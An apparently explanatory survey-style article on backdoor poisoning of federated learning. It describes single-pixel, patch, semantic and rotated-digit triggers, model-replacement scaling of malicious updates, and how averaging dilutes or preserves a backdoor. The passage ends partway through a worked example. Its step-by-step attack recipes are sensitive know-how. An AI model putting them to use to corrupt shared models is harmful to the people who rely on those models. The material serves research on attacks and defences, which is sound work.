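# Backdoor poisoning of federated learning: single-pixel and semantic triggers under averaging and robust aggregation

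## What are federated learning and a backdoor attack?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold, without collecting the data in one place. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server then averages the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the useful training data includes people's passwords and private messages.

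A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a trained model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. For example, a digit classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary digits correctly but label any image with a white pixel in the corner as a 1. Federated learning is vulnerable to backdoors because anyone who controls a client contributes directly to the shared model, and the server has few ways to check the contribution.

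### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server holds the current model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round, it sends the model to a random sample of clients. Each sampled client runs ordinary training on its own examples, usually for a few passes, which changes the parameters slightly. The client then sends back its update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages all the updates, adds the result to the shared model, and starts the next round with a fresh sample.

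The standard averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, use a version equivalent to this one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k\in S_t} p_k\,u_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of clients sampled that round, and $u_k$ is the update from client $k$. The weight $p_k$ is the client's number of training examples, $n_k$, divided by the total across the sampled clients, $N_t$. The server learning rate $\eta$ scales the mean update. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted mean of the clients' trained models. If three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples take part, their updates have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

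The server cannot count a client's examples, so a dishonest client could overstate the size of its dataset to get more weight in the average. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, prevented this in their experiments by giving every client the same $n_k$.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks produces a useful model, using two digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the classifiers started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it fitted the full training set much better than either classifier did. Every client in a federated round starts from the same parameters $w_t$, which is the condition under which averaging worked. An attacker relies on this too, because whatever one client's model has learned can pass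 into the shared model, though averaging dilutes it.

### What the server can check

The training examples never leave the clients, so the server cannot search them for wrong labels or odd marks. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that existing frameworks also do not verify that a client trained as instructed. The server can test the averaged model on its own examples, if it has any. In a plain deployment, it can also examine each update as it arrives.

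Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, removes that last option on purpose. Updates leak private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a model that predicts the next word: some of its parameters change only if a particular word occurs in the client's text, so the non-zero entries of an update amount to a list of the words that person typed. But the server needs only the sum of the updates. In the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two updates are the single numbers 5 and 9 and the mask is 40. The server receives 45 and −31, and their sum, 14, is correct. (The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random, and it has further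 steps for phones that drop out mid-round.)

Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding individual updates from the server, but this also makes attacks harder to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the server cannot tell whether the sum of the updates includes a malicious model, or who submitted it. Any defence that compares or discards individual updates needs a server that can read them.

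### Test datasets and uneven data

Most of the experiments on pixel and semantic triggers use four image collections.

- MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, in ten classes.
- EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten characters in the same format, and its images can be grouped by writer. Sun and colleagues made each of 3,383 writers a client with about 100 digits.
- Fashion-MNIST keeps the size and the ten classes of MNIST but shows items of clothing.
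- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cars, birds and cats.

If researchers give each simulated client a random sample of these images, the data is IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients often have different kinds of data; for example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. When clients' datasets differ systematically like this, the data is non-IID, and any one client's dataset may be a poor guide to the whole.

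Wu and colleagues split MNIST among ten clients that held three digit classes each, so one client might have only 0s, 3s and 8s. Compared with a split that gave each client seven classes, the shared model needed more rounds to learn the digits and fewer to learn the backdoor. By the end, both accuracy and attack success were above 98% with either split. Uneven data can also make training without an attack much slower. With one choice of settings, McMahan and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on MNIST after 20 rounds with IID data and after 229 when most clients held only two digits.

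Non-IID data also makes attacks harder to detect. Honest clients with different data send very different updates, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. A server that rejected every unusual update would also reject the update from an honest client with rare handwriting, and the variety of clients' data is a main reason for using federated learning.

### Backdoors and other poisoning

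Poisoning is any attack that corrupts training. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, which is comparatively easy to notice because a server with some test images can measure the drop. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, and the server does not know which trigger to test for.

The pixel backdoor comes from ordinary, non-federated training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network. Their attacker added mislabeled copies of MNIST digits to the training set, each with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, such as 1 labeled as 5. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's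 rate of about 0.5%. On images with the pixel, it gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. Testing the network on ordinary images therefore does not reveal such a backdoor.

However, that attacker controlled all of training. In federated learning, the attacker controls only one or a few clients, and the server averages their updates with those of the honest clients. The trigger can also be a feature already present in the scene, called a semantic trigger, which requires no editing of the image. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to label green cars as birds.

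A malicious client can plant a backdoor in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes training examples, say by adding the pixel to some images and relabelling them, and lets the client's training software run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself, and may alter the training procedure, edit the parameters afterwards, or multiply the update so that it counts for more in the average. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) observe in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, since the server never sees the data.

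Model poisoning can also require far fewer compromised clients than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% success by model poisoning and 400 by data poisoning. Data poisoning is still common in the research. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) catalogues nineteen studies in which several malicious clients work together. Twelve of those attacks poison only the local data, one manipulates only the updates, and six do both.

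### Measuring success

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay unchanged. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Papers differ on which inputs they count for this rate.

The cleanest general definition, which Lian and colleagues use, leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true label and $y^*$ for the attacker's label. Then:

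$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y^* \text{ and } f(T(x)) = y^*}{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y^*}$$

Older definitions are looser. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) measures attack success as the percentage of all backdoor instances that the model classifies as the target label. Suppose the attacker's label is "bird" and the tester adds the pixel to every image in a balanced ten-class test set. A tenth of the images are birds, so a model with no backdoor scores about 10% by classifying them correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured 10% on CIFAR-10 even when a plain data-poisoning attack with a pixel pattern failed completely.

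If the true success rate on non-target images is $s$, and the model still recognises the real birds, the looser count gives $0.1 + 0.9s$. This barely changes a true rate of 95%, which becomes 95.5%, but it raises a true rate of zero to 10%. The difference matters for judging defences, which depends on low figures. A reported 10% can mean that the backdoor is gone or that it still works on one non-target image in ten, depending on which count was used.

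Some experiments further restrict which test inputs they count. Wu and colleagues add the trigger only to test images of one victim class, for example 9s that the attacker wants the model to read as 1s. This removes the target class from the denominator, but a model can still confuse the two classes without a backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this confusion in models trained on clean labels, which classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A 6% success rate for dog-to-cat is therefore no higher than the error rate without a backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) addresses the same problem by counting only inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger.

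Semantic triggers have a different weakness because few test images exist. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave 27 of them to the attacker and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. That test gives a precise success rate for those three photographs but much weaker evidence about green cars in general.

### Counting attackers

"One per cent malicious clients" can mean one per cent of all clients or one per cent of those sampled in a given round. These shares can be very different, and only sampled clients affect the model.

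Sun and colleagues sampled 30 clients per round. If 3.3% of all clients are malicious, a round contains one malicious client on average. The number follows a hypergeometric distribution because clients are drawn without replacement, and a little over a third of rounds contain none. If 0.33% are malicious, about one round in ten contains an attacker. Many experiments instead place an attacker in every round. In one EMNIST set-up, Naseri and colleagues sampled 24 of 2,400 clients per round and always included one attacker. That attacker was 0.04% of the population but about 4% of every round. Under random sampling, the attacker would need about 100 devices to average one per round.

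Most of the studies in the catalogue by Lian and colleagues report only the malicious share of the client population, so it is unclear how many malicious updates reached the model. In the small simulations, the malicious share of clients equals the malicious share of updates because every client takes part in every round. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, for example, one attacker among ten clients makes up 10% of both.

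Real systems are much larger. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that the literature assumes unrealistic percentages of compromised clients and total numbers of clients for production systems. It studies untargeted poisoning, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors. Sun and colleagues suggest that ten million or more clients is realistic for mobile devices, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Compromising one per cent of ten million clients would mean compromising 100,000 phones.

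## How are a single-pixel trigger and a rotated-digit trigger made?

To make either trigger, the attacker alters some of a compromised client's images and relabels them. A single-pixel trigger adds a feature that ordinary digits never contain. Rotating a digit only puts its existing strokes in an unusual position, which makes the trigger's effect harder to predict.

### One white pixel

Naseri and colleagues built their single-pixel trigger on EMNIST digits. The attacker turns the bottom-right pixel of each image from black to white and changes the label to 0. The client then trains as usual, with five passes over its images in batches of 20. To use the backdoor later, the attacker whitens the same pixel in a new image. (In their plain federated experiment this worked on about 88% of triggered images.)

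The trigger changes one of the image's 784 brightness values, or about 0.13%. Let $m$ be a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger sits and a 0 everywhere else, and let $v$ hold the brightness values that the trigger writes. The triggered image is then:

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For the single-pixel trigger, $m$ has one 1, in the bottom-right corner, and $v$ is white there. For a larger patch, $m$ has more 1s. The formula covers any trigger that overwrites fixed pixels, but not rotation, which moves the existing pixels.

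### Why the attacker also trains on clean images

If a client trained only on altered images, which all have the label 0, its model could fit them perfectly by always predicting 0, without using the white pixel. Its update would then push the shared model towards classifying every digit as 0, and the drop in main-task accuracy could expose the attack.

The usual remedy is to train on clean and triggered images together. The attacker's client looks for parameters $w$ that make this total small:

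$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{triggered}} \ell\big(f_w(T(x)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is, and $y^*$ is the attacker's label. If an image of a 7 appears in both sums, its clean copy has the label 7 and its triggered copy has the label 0. The copies differ in a single pixel, so the model can fit both only if its answer depends on that pixel. The clean images also keep the client's model accurate on ordinary digits.

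Naseri and colleagues describe altering all of the attacker's pictures, which would leave that client with no clean copies. Main-task accuracy still fell only from 94% to 92%, presumably because updates from the 23 honest clients in each round pull the average towards classifying ordinary digits correctly.

Other recipes fix the number of backdoor images in each batch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images in every batch of 64 for their car triggers, and 5 in every batch of 64 for a pixel pattern on CIFAR-10. Each attacking client had 640 ordinary images for the car triggers but needed 20,000 for the pixel pattern, because with fewer the model overfitted and labelled most inputs as birds. This is probably because a pixel pattern has to work on any image, so the model must learn to distinguish "pattern" from "no pattern" across all ten classes, while a green-car trigger involves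 only a small part of one class. Needing so many images is also a practical obstacle, since 20,000 is about thirty times what an honest client held in that experiment.

### Larger patches

Many experiments use a small patch instead of one pixel. In *PRECAD*, Gu, Li and Xiong (2021) whitened a 2 × 2 square in the bottom-right corner of MNIST digits and labelled the images 0. They trained on a mix of these and correctly labelled digits. No image in the original test set has white pixels in that corner, so they had to alter the test images too.

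Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, used a 5-by-5-pixel plus sign, and repeated their tests with a square, a copyright symbol and the Apple logo. They restricted the backdoor to one class, aiming for a model that would classify a sandal with the plus sign as a sneaker, or a 1 with the plus sign as a 7. Each malicious client added the sign to half of its images of the chosen class, which taught the model the backdoor faster than the other proportions they tried.

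They also estimated how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer. For a sandal with the plus sign, a model trained without an attack relied on pixels on or around the shoe, while the poisoned model relied almost entirely on the plus sign and answered "sneaker" with 100% confidence. This is only one image, but it fits the account above, in which the model learns a shortcut from the mark to the label.

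A patch can also change what the image shows. Ozdayi and colleagues placed a plus sign at the top left of the object, where the extra strokes make a 1 start to resemble a 7. In their main results, a model trained with no attackers labelled 21.1% of the marked 1s as 7s. An appendix table gives 0% for the no-attack baseline with the same sign, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A single corner pixel avoids this problem because it is well away from the digit's strokes.

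### Why a dark corner makes learning easy

The corner of a digit image is a convenient place for a trigger because it is always black. Consider a unit in the first layer of a simple network, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $a_i$ and adds up the results to give $z$. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with that weight:

$$z = \sum_i a_i x_i + b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_i$$

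If black is stored as 0, then $x_i = 0$ for the corner pixel of every clean digit. This weight's gradient is therefore zero on clean digits, so honest clients never change it. Its value also has no effect on the model's answers for those digits. On the attacker's client, the triggered images all have a white corner pixel and the label 0, so training on each of them changes the weight to favour the answer 0.

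This is exact only for a network with a separate weight for every pixel. Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small set of weights at every position. Much of the reasoning still applies, because the later layers usually have separate weights for the corner region, and that region looks the same in every clean digit. Some software rescales images so that black is a nonzero constant. Honest training then changes the corner weight, but the weight still does not help distinguish one digit from another.

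The corner of a colour photograph in CIFAR-10, by contrast, might show sky, road, fur or a white studio background, so a white corner pixel can occur in a picture of any class. Honest clients therefore hold images that contain the trigger and have the correct label. From birds, trucks and cats with white corners, the model learns not to associate a white corner with any one class. To stand out, the trigger has to be a pattern that photographs rarely contain, such as several pixels in a fixed arrangement. The gradient argument predicts that one pixel will be harder to learn in photographs than in digits, but not how much harder.

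### Competing meanings of "semantic"

Researchers use "semantic backdoor" for at least two different attacks, and a third kind of trigger falls between the categories.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues define a semantic backdoor as one that works on unmodified digital inputs. They relabelled three kinds of CIFAR-10 image as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes (21 images) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12 images). The striped wall is in the background, so a semantic trigger in their sense need not be a property of the object itself. Gu and colleagues reused the striped wall in the PRECAD experiments, training on the 12 images and testing on altered versions of 4 more from the CIFAR-10 test set.

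A model could memorise so few pictures, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues added random noise to the backdoor images to help it generalise. They also gave the attacker every training image with the chosen feature, so no honest client had a green car labelled "car". They say this is not essential, but the shared model forgets the backdoor faster when honest clients have similar images. Naseri and colleagues likewise assigned the red cars in CIFAR-10 to their attacker, who labelled them as cats. In practice, many people photograph red cars, and an attacker could not remove those images from their data.

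Bagdasaryan and colleagues illustrate the advantage of such a trigger with an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Once the backdoor is in the shared model, every car using the model makes the mistake whenever it passes the advertisement. With a pixel trigger, the attacker would need access to each car's camera images. They argue that an attacker with that access does not need a backdoor, because a specially computed distortion of the image can fool an unmodified model. This argument is strong in federated learning because a malicious client receives a copy of the model and can compute distortions against it. Pixel triggers remain popular in research partly because researchers can easily test them by adding the pixel to thousands of test images.

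Ozdayi and colleagues use "semantic" differently, equating semantic backdoors with label-flipping, in which the attacker relabels images of a whole class without adding a pattern, for example by calling every 1 a 7. Every honest client with 1s then has examples that contradict the attacker's labels. A successful attack would also lower the model's accuracy by about a tenth on a balanced set of ten digits, which hardly fits the usual definition of a backdoor.

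The two meanings produce claims that seem contradictory but can both be true, because they compare pattern triggers with different attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors "strictly more powerful" than pixel patterns, referring to what the attacker must do at test time. Ozdayi and colleagues call pattern triggers "strictly more powerful than semantic backdoors", referring to training. They found that a pattern trigger succeeded without scaling up the malicious update, whereas they say label-flipping requires scaling.

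Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, avoid some of this confusion by testing three kinds of backdoor. The first makes the model misclassify a specific set of images that have no feature in common. The second uses a bright pixel pattern in the corner of the image, and the third uses a natural feature such as a green car.

Sunglasses are a borderline case. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a special hat or pair of glasses as a semantic trigger because the attacker can wear it in front of the camera without editing the digital image. An attacker could also use software to add sunglasses to an existing photograph. The result may look the same, and the sunglasses are still a meaningful attribute of a face, but this method requires access to the file, as a single-pixel trigger does. The same ambiguity arises with text. Naseri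 and colleagues apply the term "semantic" to both a sentence about London that a user might type unprompted and the phrase "I feel great", which the attacker inserts into tweets.

### Turning a digit

To make a rotated-digit trigger, the attacker turns some images by a fixed angle and gives them the chosen label. For example, every digit lying on its side might become a 0. If $c$ is the centre of the image and $R_{-\theta}$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$ in the opposite direction, the new brightness at position $p$ is:

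$$T_\theta(x)(p) = x\big(c + R_{-\theta}(p-c)\big)$$

To rotate a digit, the software finds where each point of the new image came from in the original and copies that value. A quarter-turn moves all 784 pixel values without changing any of them, so the rotated digit has exactly the same amount of black and white as the original. No single pixel reveals the trigger, so the model has to recognise an arrangement of strokes. At other angles, the source point usually falls between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values, which softens the strokes slightly. That blur could become an unintended part of the trigger.

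Rotating a rectangular image also leaves empty triangles in the corners, which standard software fills with black. These are invisible on a digit with a black background but conspicuous on a photograph, where a model could learn the black corners instead of the rotation. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by rotating a larger area of each photograph and then cropping it.

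A rotated digit is semantic in the sense that orientation is a meaningful property of the image rather than an added mark. It meets the stricter test of Bagdasaryan and colleagues only if the rotation occurs without editing the image file, as when someone writes on a sideways sheet of paper or holds a phone at an angle. An attacker who rotates an existing image with software is editing it, so that trigger does not meet the test.

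Rotation also has complications that a white pixel does not. People slant their handwriting, so digits rotated by a small angle resemble some that honest clients already have. A half-turn can make a 6 look like a 9 and vice versa, and it barely changes many handwritten 0s, 1s and 8s. If the attacker wants upside-down digits classified as 0s, honest clients with 9s counteract the attack on 6s, because they train the model to classify images that look like upside-down 6s as 9s. If the attacker's label is 9, upside-down 6s will count as successes even in a model with no backdoor. A useful test would therefore report results for each digit separately and run the same rotated digits through an honestly trained model.

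### Rotation in ordinary training

*Just Rotate it* is the most detailed study of rotation triggers among the works discussed here, but it tested ordinary training, not federated learning. The attacker could only insert mislabelled images into a single training set. Its success rates show how easily a network learns a rotation trigger, but because the model was never averaged with others, they don't show how much of the backdoor would remain in a shared model.

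Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers on two datasets. One holds 39,211 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the attacker wanted the classifier to label rotated signs as 20 km/h speed limits. The other holds faces from YouTube videos, from which the researchers used 100 training images of each of 100 people. The rotated images came from a single class, such as stop signs, in one version of the attack and from many classes in the other. The table gives some of the attack success rates. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied.

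| Images the attacker turned | Poisoning rate | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.01% | 14.7% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | 65.9% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Many kinds of sign | 0.3% | 32.3% | 59.7% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Many kinds of sign | 3% | 72.0% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| One person's face | 0.01% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Many people's faces | 1% | 56.4% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

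The lowest rate for stop signs amounts to four images. Accuracy on upright images stayed within one percentage point of the honest model's in every case. The single-face results look even more striking because 0.01% of 10,000 images is one image, but each person had only ten images for testing the trigger, so a single image accounts for the difference between 90% and 100%.

Fifteen degrees was much less effective than the larger angles. Wu and colleagues explain this by the natural tilt of photographs. In their model, the tilt of ordinary images follows a bell curve centred on 0° with spread $\sigma$, the tilt of poisoned images follows the same curve centred on the trigger angle $\beta$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the training set is poisoned. The best possible classifier that sees an image tilted by $x$ degrees would give the attacker's label this probability:

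$$P(\text{attacker's label}\mid x) = \frac{\rho\,D_\beta(x)}{(1-\rho)\,D_0(x) + \rho\,D_\beta(x)}$$

$D_0$ and $D_\beta$ are the two bell curves. In a made-up example, $\sigma$ is 5° and 0.1% of the training images are poisoned. At a trigger angle of 15°, poisoned images are 90 times as likely as ordinary ones to have exactly that tilt, but there are about 1,000 times as many ordinary images, so an image with that tilt has about an 8% probability of being poisoned. At 30° the probability is almost 100%, because practically no ordinary image tilts that far. Handwriting with a strong natural slant has a larger $\sigma$, so a rotation trigger for digits would need a larger angle to be distinguishable from ordinary variation.

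The formula also predicts that turning a test image slightly past the trigger angle will help the attacker. In the experiments, a model poisoned at 15° was indeed most vulnerable at 20°. A model poisoned at 90° gave the attacker's label at least half the time at any angle from 75° to 110°, so an attacker who turns a sheet of paper by hand does not need to be precise.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trigger works without editing the image file. They rotated a real stop sign, using a phone taped to it as a level, and took 30 photographs at each angle. With 0.05% poisoning, the model classified the sign as a speed limit in 94% of cases at 45° and 52% at 15°. The poisoned training images showed the whole scene rotated, but in these photographs only the sign was rotated, so the model had evidently learned the orientation of the sign itself.

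In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues tested object detection, where a model must find and name the things in a picture. They pasted rotated bottles into photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection. With 1% poisoning, the detector labelled between 94% and 99% of rotated bottles as people, depending on the angle. In a second version, the attacker wanted the detector to miss the bottle, and at 90° it missed 94.9%. But a detector with no backdoor already missed 79.7% of bottles at that angle, so most of the misses came from the ordinary weakness of neural networks on objects in unusual positions.

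### Rotated digits from honest clients

Federated-learning researchers also use rotated digits to simulate honest differences between real clients. In the Rotated MNIST benchmark, clients hold digits at different orientations. In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025) copied MNIST at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and divided the copies among 40 clients, ten for each orientation. They aimed to recognise the four groups and train a separate model for each. They built other datasets, Backdoor MNIST and Backdoor CIFAR10, to represent adversarial clients.

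An honest client in Rotated MNIST and an attacker with a rotation trigger may hold the same images. The honest client labels a sideways 7 as 7, while the attacker labels it as, for example, 0. As with rare handwriting, a defence that treats sideways digits as suspicious would reject honest clients. These clients also help counter the backdoor, because they supply correctly labelled sideways digits, which ordinary MNIST lacks.

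The nearest evidence on how well this works comes from the data augmentation tests in *Just Rotate it*. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training images, in this case turned copies that keep their labels. When Wu and colleagues turned all training images by random angles of up to 45° either way, attack success on many kinds of traffic sign fell below 1% for triggers of 15°, 30° and 45°. A 90° trigger, outside that range, still succeeded 73.6% of the time. On faces, a 45° trigger succeeded 58.4% of the time even though the augmentation covered that angle. After augmentation, a traffic-sign model poisoned at 30° was safe at that angle but gave the attacker's label up to about 60% of the time between 65° and 80°.

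Randomly rotating images through the full 360 degrees reduced the attack's success to nearly zero at every trigger angle. Wu and colleagues caution that this usually lowers accuracy, especially when direction matters, as with left-turn and right-turn signs. Digits have the same problem because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The augmentation also rotated the poisoned images, whereas in federated learning, honest clients with rotated digits would leave the attacker's images unchanged.

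The table below compares the triggers on the points that matter most for the experiments. For the natural features, the entries about honest clients describe ordinary data, before researchers move any images to the attacker.

| Trigger | Must someone alter the image file at test time? | Do honest clients hold contrary examples? | How visible is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white corner pixel on a digit | Yes | No, the corner is always black | A dot that is easy to overlook |
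| 2 × 2 white corner patch on a digit | Yes | No | A small square, noticeable on inspection |
| Plus sign or logo | Yes | Very unlikely | Plain to see, and may change the digit's shape |
| Green or red car | No | Yes, more for common colours | In full view, but looks ordinary |
| Striped wall behind a car | No | A few | In full view, but looks ordinary |
| Sunglasses | Only if the attacker adds them with software | Yes, unless the pair is unusual | In full view, but looks ordinary |
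| Digit tilted by 15° | Only if the attacker turns it with software | Yes, from slanted handwriting | Hard to tell from normal writing |
| Digit turned by 90° | Only if the attacker turns it with software | Few in MNIST, many in Rotated MNIST | Obvious for most digits, with no added mark |
| Digit turned by 180° | Only if the attacker turns it with software | Yes for 6 and 9, and for near-symmetrical 0, 1 and 8 | Obvious for some digits, hard to see for others |
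| Whole class relabelled | No | Yes, on every client with that class | Nothing to see in the image, but accuracy on the class falls |

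## What does averaging do to a poisoned update?

Training on altered images puts a backdoor into one client's model. The server then averages that client's update with the honest ones, which shrinks the malicious change but does not always remove it. Whether the backdoor survives depends largely on how the honest updates change the same parameters.

### Dilution

Suppose 24 clients with equally large datasets take part in a round, as in the EMNIST set-up of Naseri and colleagues, and one of them is malicious. With a server learning rate of 1, averaging adds 1/24 of each update, or about 4.2%, to the shared model. If the attacker's training raises a parameter by 2.4 and the honest clients don't change it, the parameter rises by 0.1 in the shared model. If each of the 23 honest clients lowers it by 0.2, it falls by about 0.09 instead.

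In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested data poisoning on Fashion-MNIST with ten clients per round. They gave one client up to 1,000 copies of a single sandal image, all labelled "sneaker", and let it train normally. This had no effect on how the shared model classified the sandal, and they attributed the failure to averaging. But the honest clients held many correctly labelled sandals, so their updates probably counteracted the attack as well as diluting it.

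In *Sniper Backdoor*, Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022) mention that an attacker can counter dilution by enlarging the malicious update or spreading the backdoor over several clients. An attacker can also keep sending small contributions, but this works only if honest training does not undo them between rounds.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how much to enlarge the update. Take the FedAvg formula and separate the attacker's term, with $m$ for the malicious client:

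$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,p_m u_m + \eta\sum_{k\neq m} p_k u_k$$

The attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the next shared model to equal it. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives:

$$u_m = \frac{X-w_t}{\eta\,p_m} \;-\; \frac{1}{p_m}\sum_{k\neq m} p_k u_k$$

The attacker does not know the second term, because it contains the other clients' updates from the same round. If those updates nearly cancel, the attacker can drop it:

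$$u_m \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,p_m}\,(X-w_t)$$

An ordinary client that had trained the model $X$ would send the update $X - w_t$. In model replacement, the attacker multiplies this update by $1/(\eta p_m)$, which is 24 in the example, before sending it. This makes the update 24 times its normal length, so a server that limits the length of updates is likely to shrink or reject it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled the poisoned update by a factor of 100 on CIFAR-10, although only ten clients took part in each round. Their server divided the sum of the updates by the total of 100 clients, so the shared model moved a tenth of the way towards the participating clients' average. In the notation above, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $p_m$ is 1/10.

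### Do the honest updates cancel?

Putting the scaled update back into the FedAvg formula shows the error in the approximation:

$$w_{t+1} = X + \eta\sum_{k\neq m} p_k u_k$$

The shared model becomes the attacker's target $X$ plus the honest clients' contribution. Early in training, the honest clients are all learning the same basic patterns, so their updates agree. If all 23 raise a parameter by 0.2, the shared model misses $X$ by 0.19. Near convergence, their updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out. If 11 clients raise the parameter by 0.2 and 12 lower it by 0.2, the shared model misses $X$ by less than 0.01.

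In their study of backdoor mitigation, Wu and colleagues found that the honest updates did not cancel out during training, so they replaced the theoretical factor of $N$, the number of clients, with an adjustable one between 1 and $N$. The more similar the clients' datasets were, the larger the factor they needed for a good backdoor. They do not explain this, but similar clients may send similar updates, which add up to a larger total.

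An attacker could try to estimate the missing term from earlier rounds and subtract it. When Bhagoji and colleagues did this, the attack became less successful and the shared model trained less well.

They also say that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works in any round but better near convergence. The two groups may disagree partly because they define success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, and they found that the model quickly lost backdoors inserted in very early rounds.

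Scaling an update enlarges all of it, not just the malicious part. Bhagoji and colleagues found that this harmed the shared model when the update came from ordinary data poisoning. In the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, even scaling factors above 100 did not ruin main-task accuracy. Their attacker trained on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples at a low learning rate, so the update probably contained little that would harm that accuracy when scaled.

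### Why a pixel trigger can survive without scaling

A small model shows how diluted contributions can build up. Consider a logistic classifier that decides only whether a digit gets the attacker's label, 0. Let $s$ be the evidence from the digit's strokes, $x$ the brightness of the trigger pixel, and $a$ the weight on that pixel. With $y = 1$ for images labelled 0 and $y = 0$ for all others, the model's probability for the label 0 and the gradient of the loss are:

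$$P = \sigma(s + a x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (P - y)\,x$$

The honest gradient is exactly 0 because the corner is always black, so honest clients dilute the attacker's change to $a$ but never reverse it. On a triggered image, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, so the attacker's training always raises $a$. If the attacker has a share $p$ of the average and takes one gradient step of size $h$ per round, the shared weight follows this rule:

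$$a_{t+1} = a_t + h\,p\,\big(1-\sigma(s+a_t)\big)$$

Let $p$ be 1/24 and $h$ be 2.4. This step size is realistic because each client in the EMNIST set-up of Naseri and colleagues takes 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, for a total of 2.5. Suppose a 7 has strokes that give $s = -3$, so the model initially gives it a 4.7% probability of being a 0. After one round of training, the attacker's own model gives the triggered 7 a 33% probability of being a 0. In the shared model, from which the next round starts, the probability has risen only to 5.2%.

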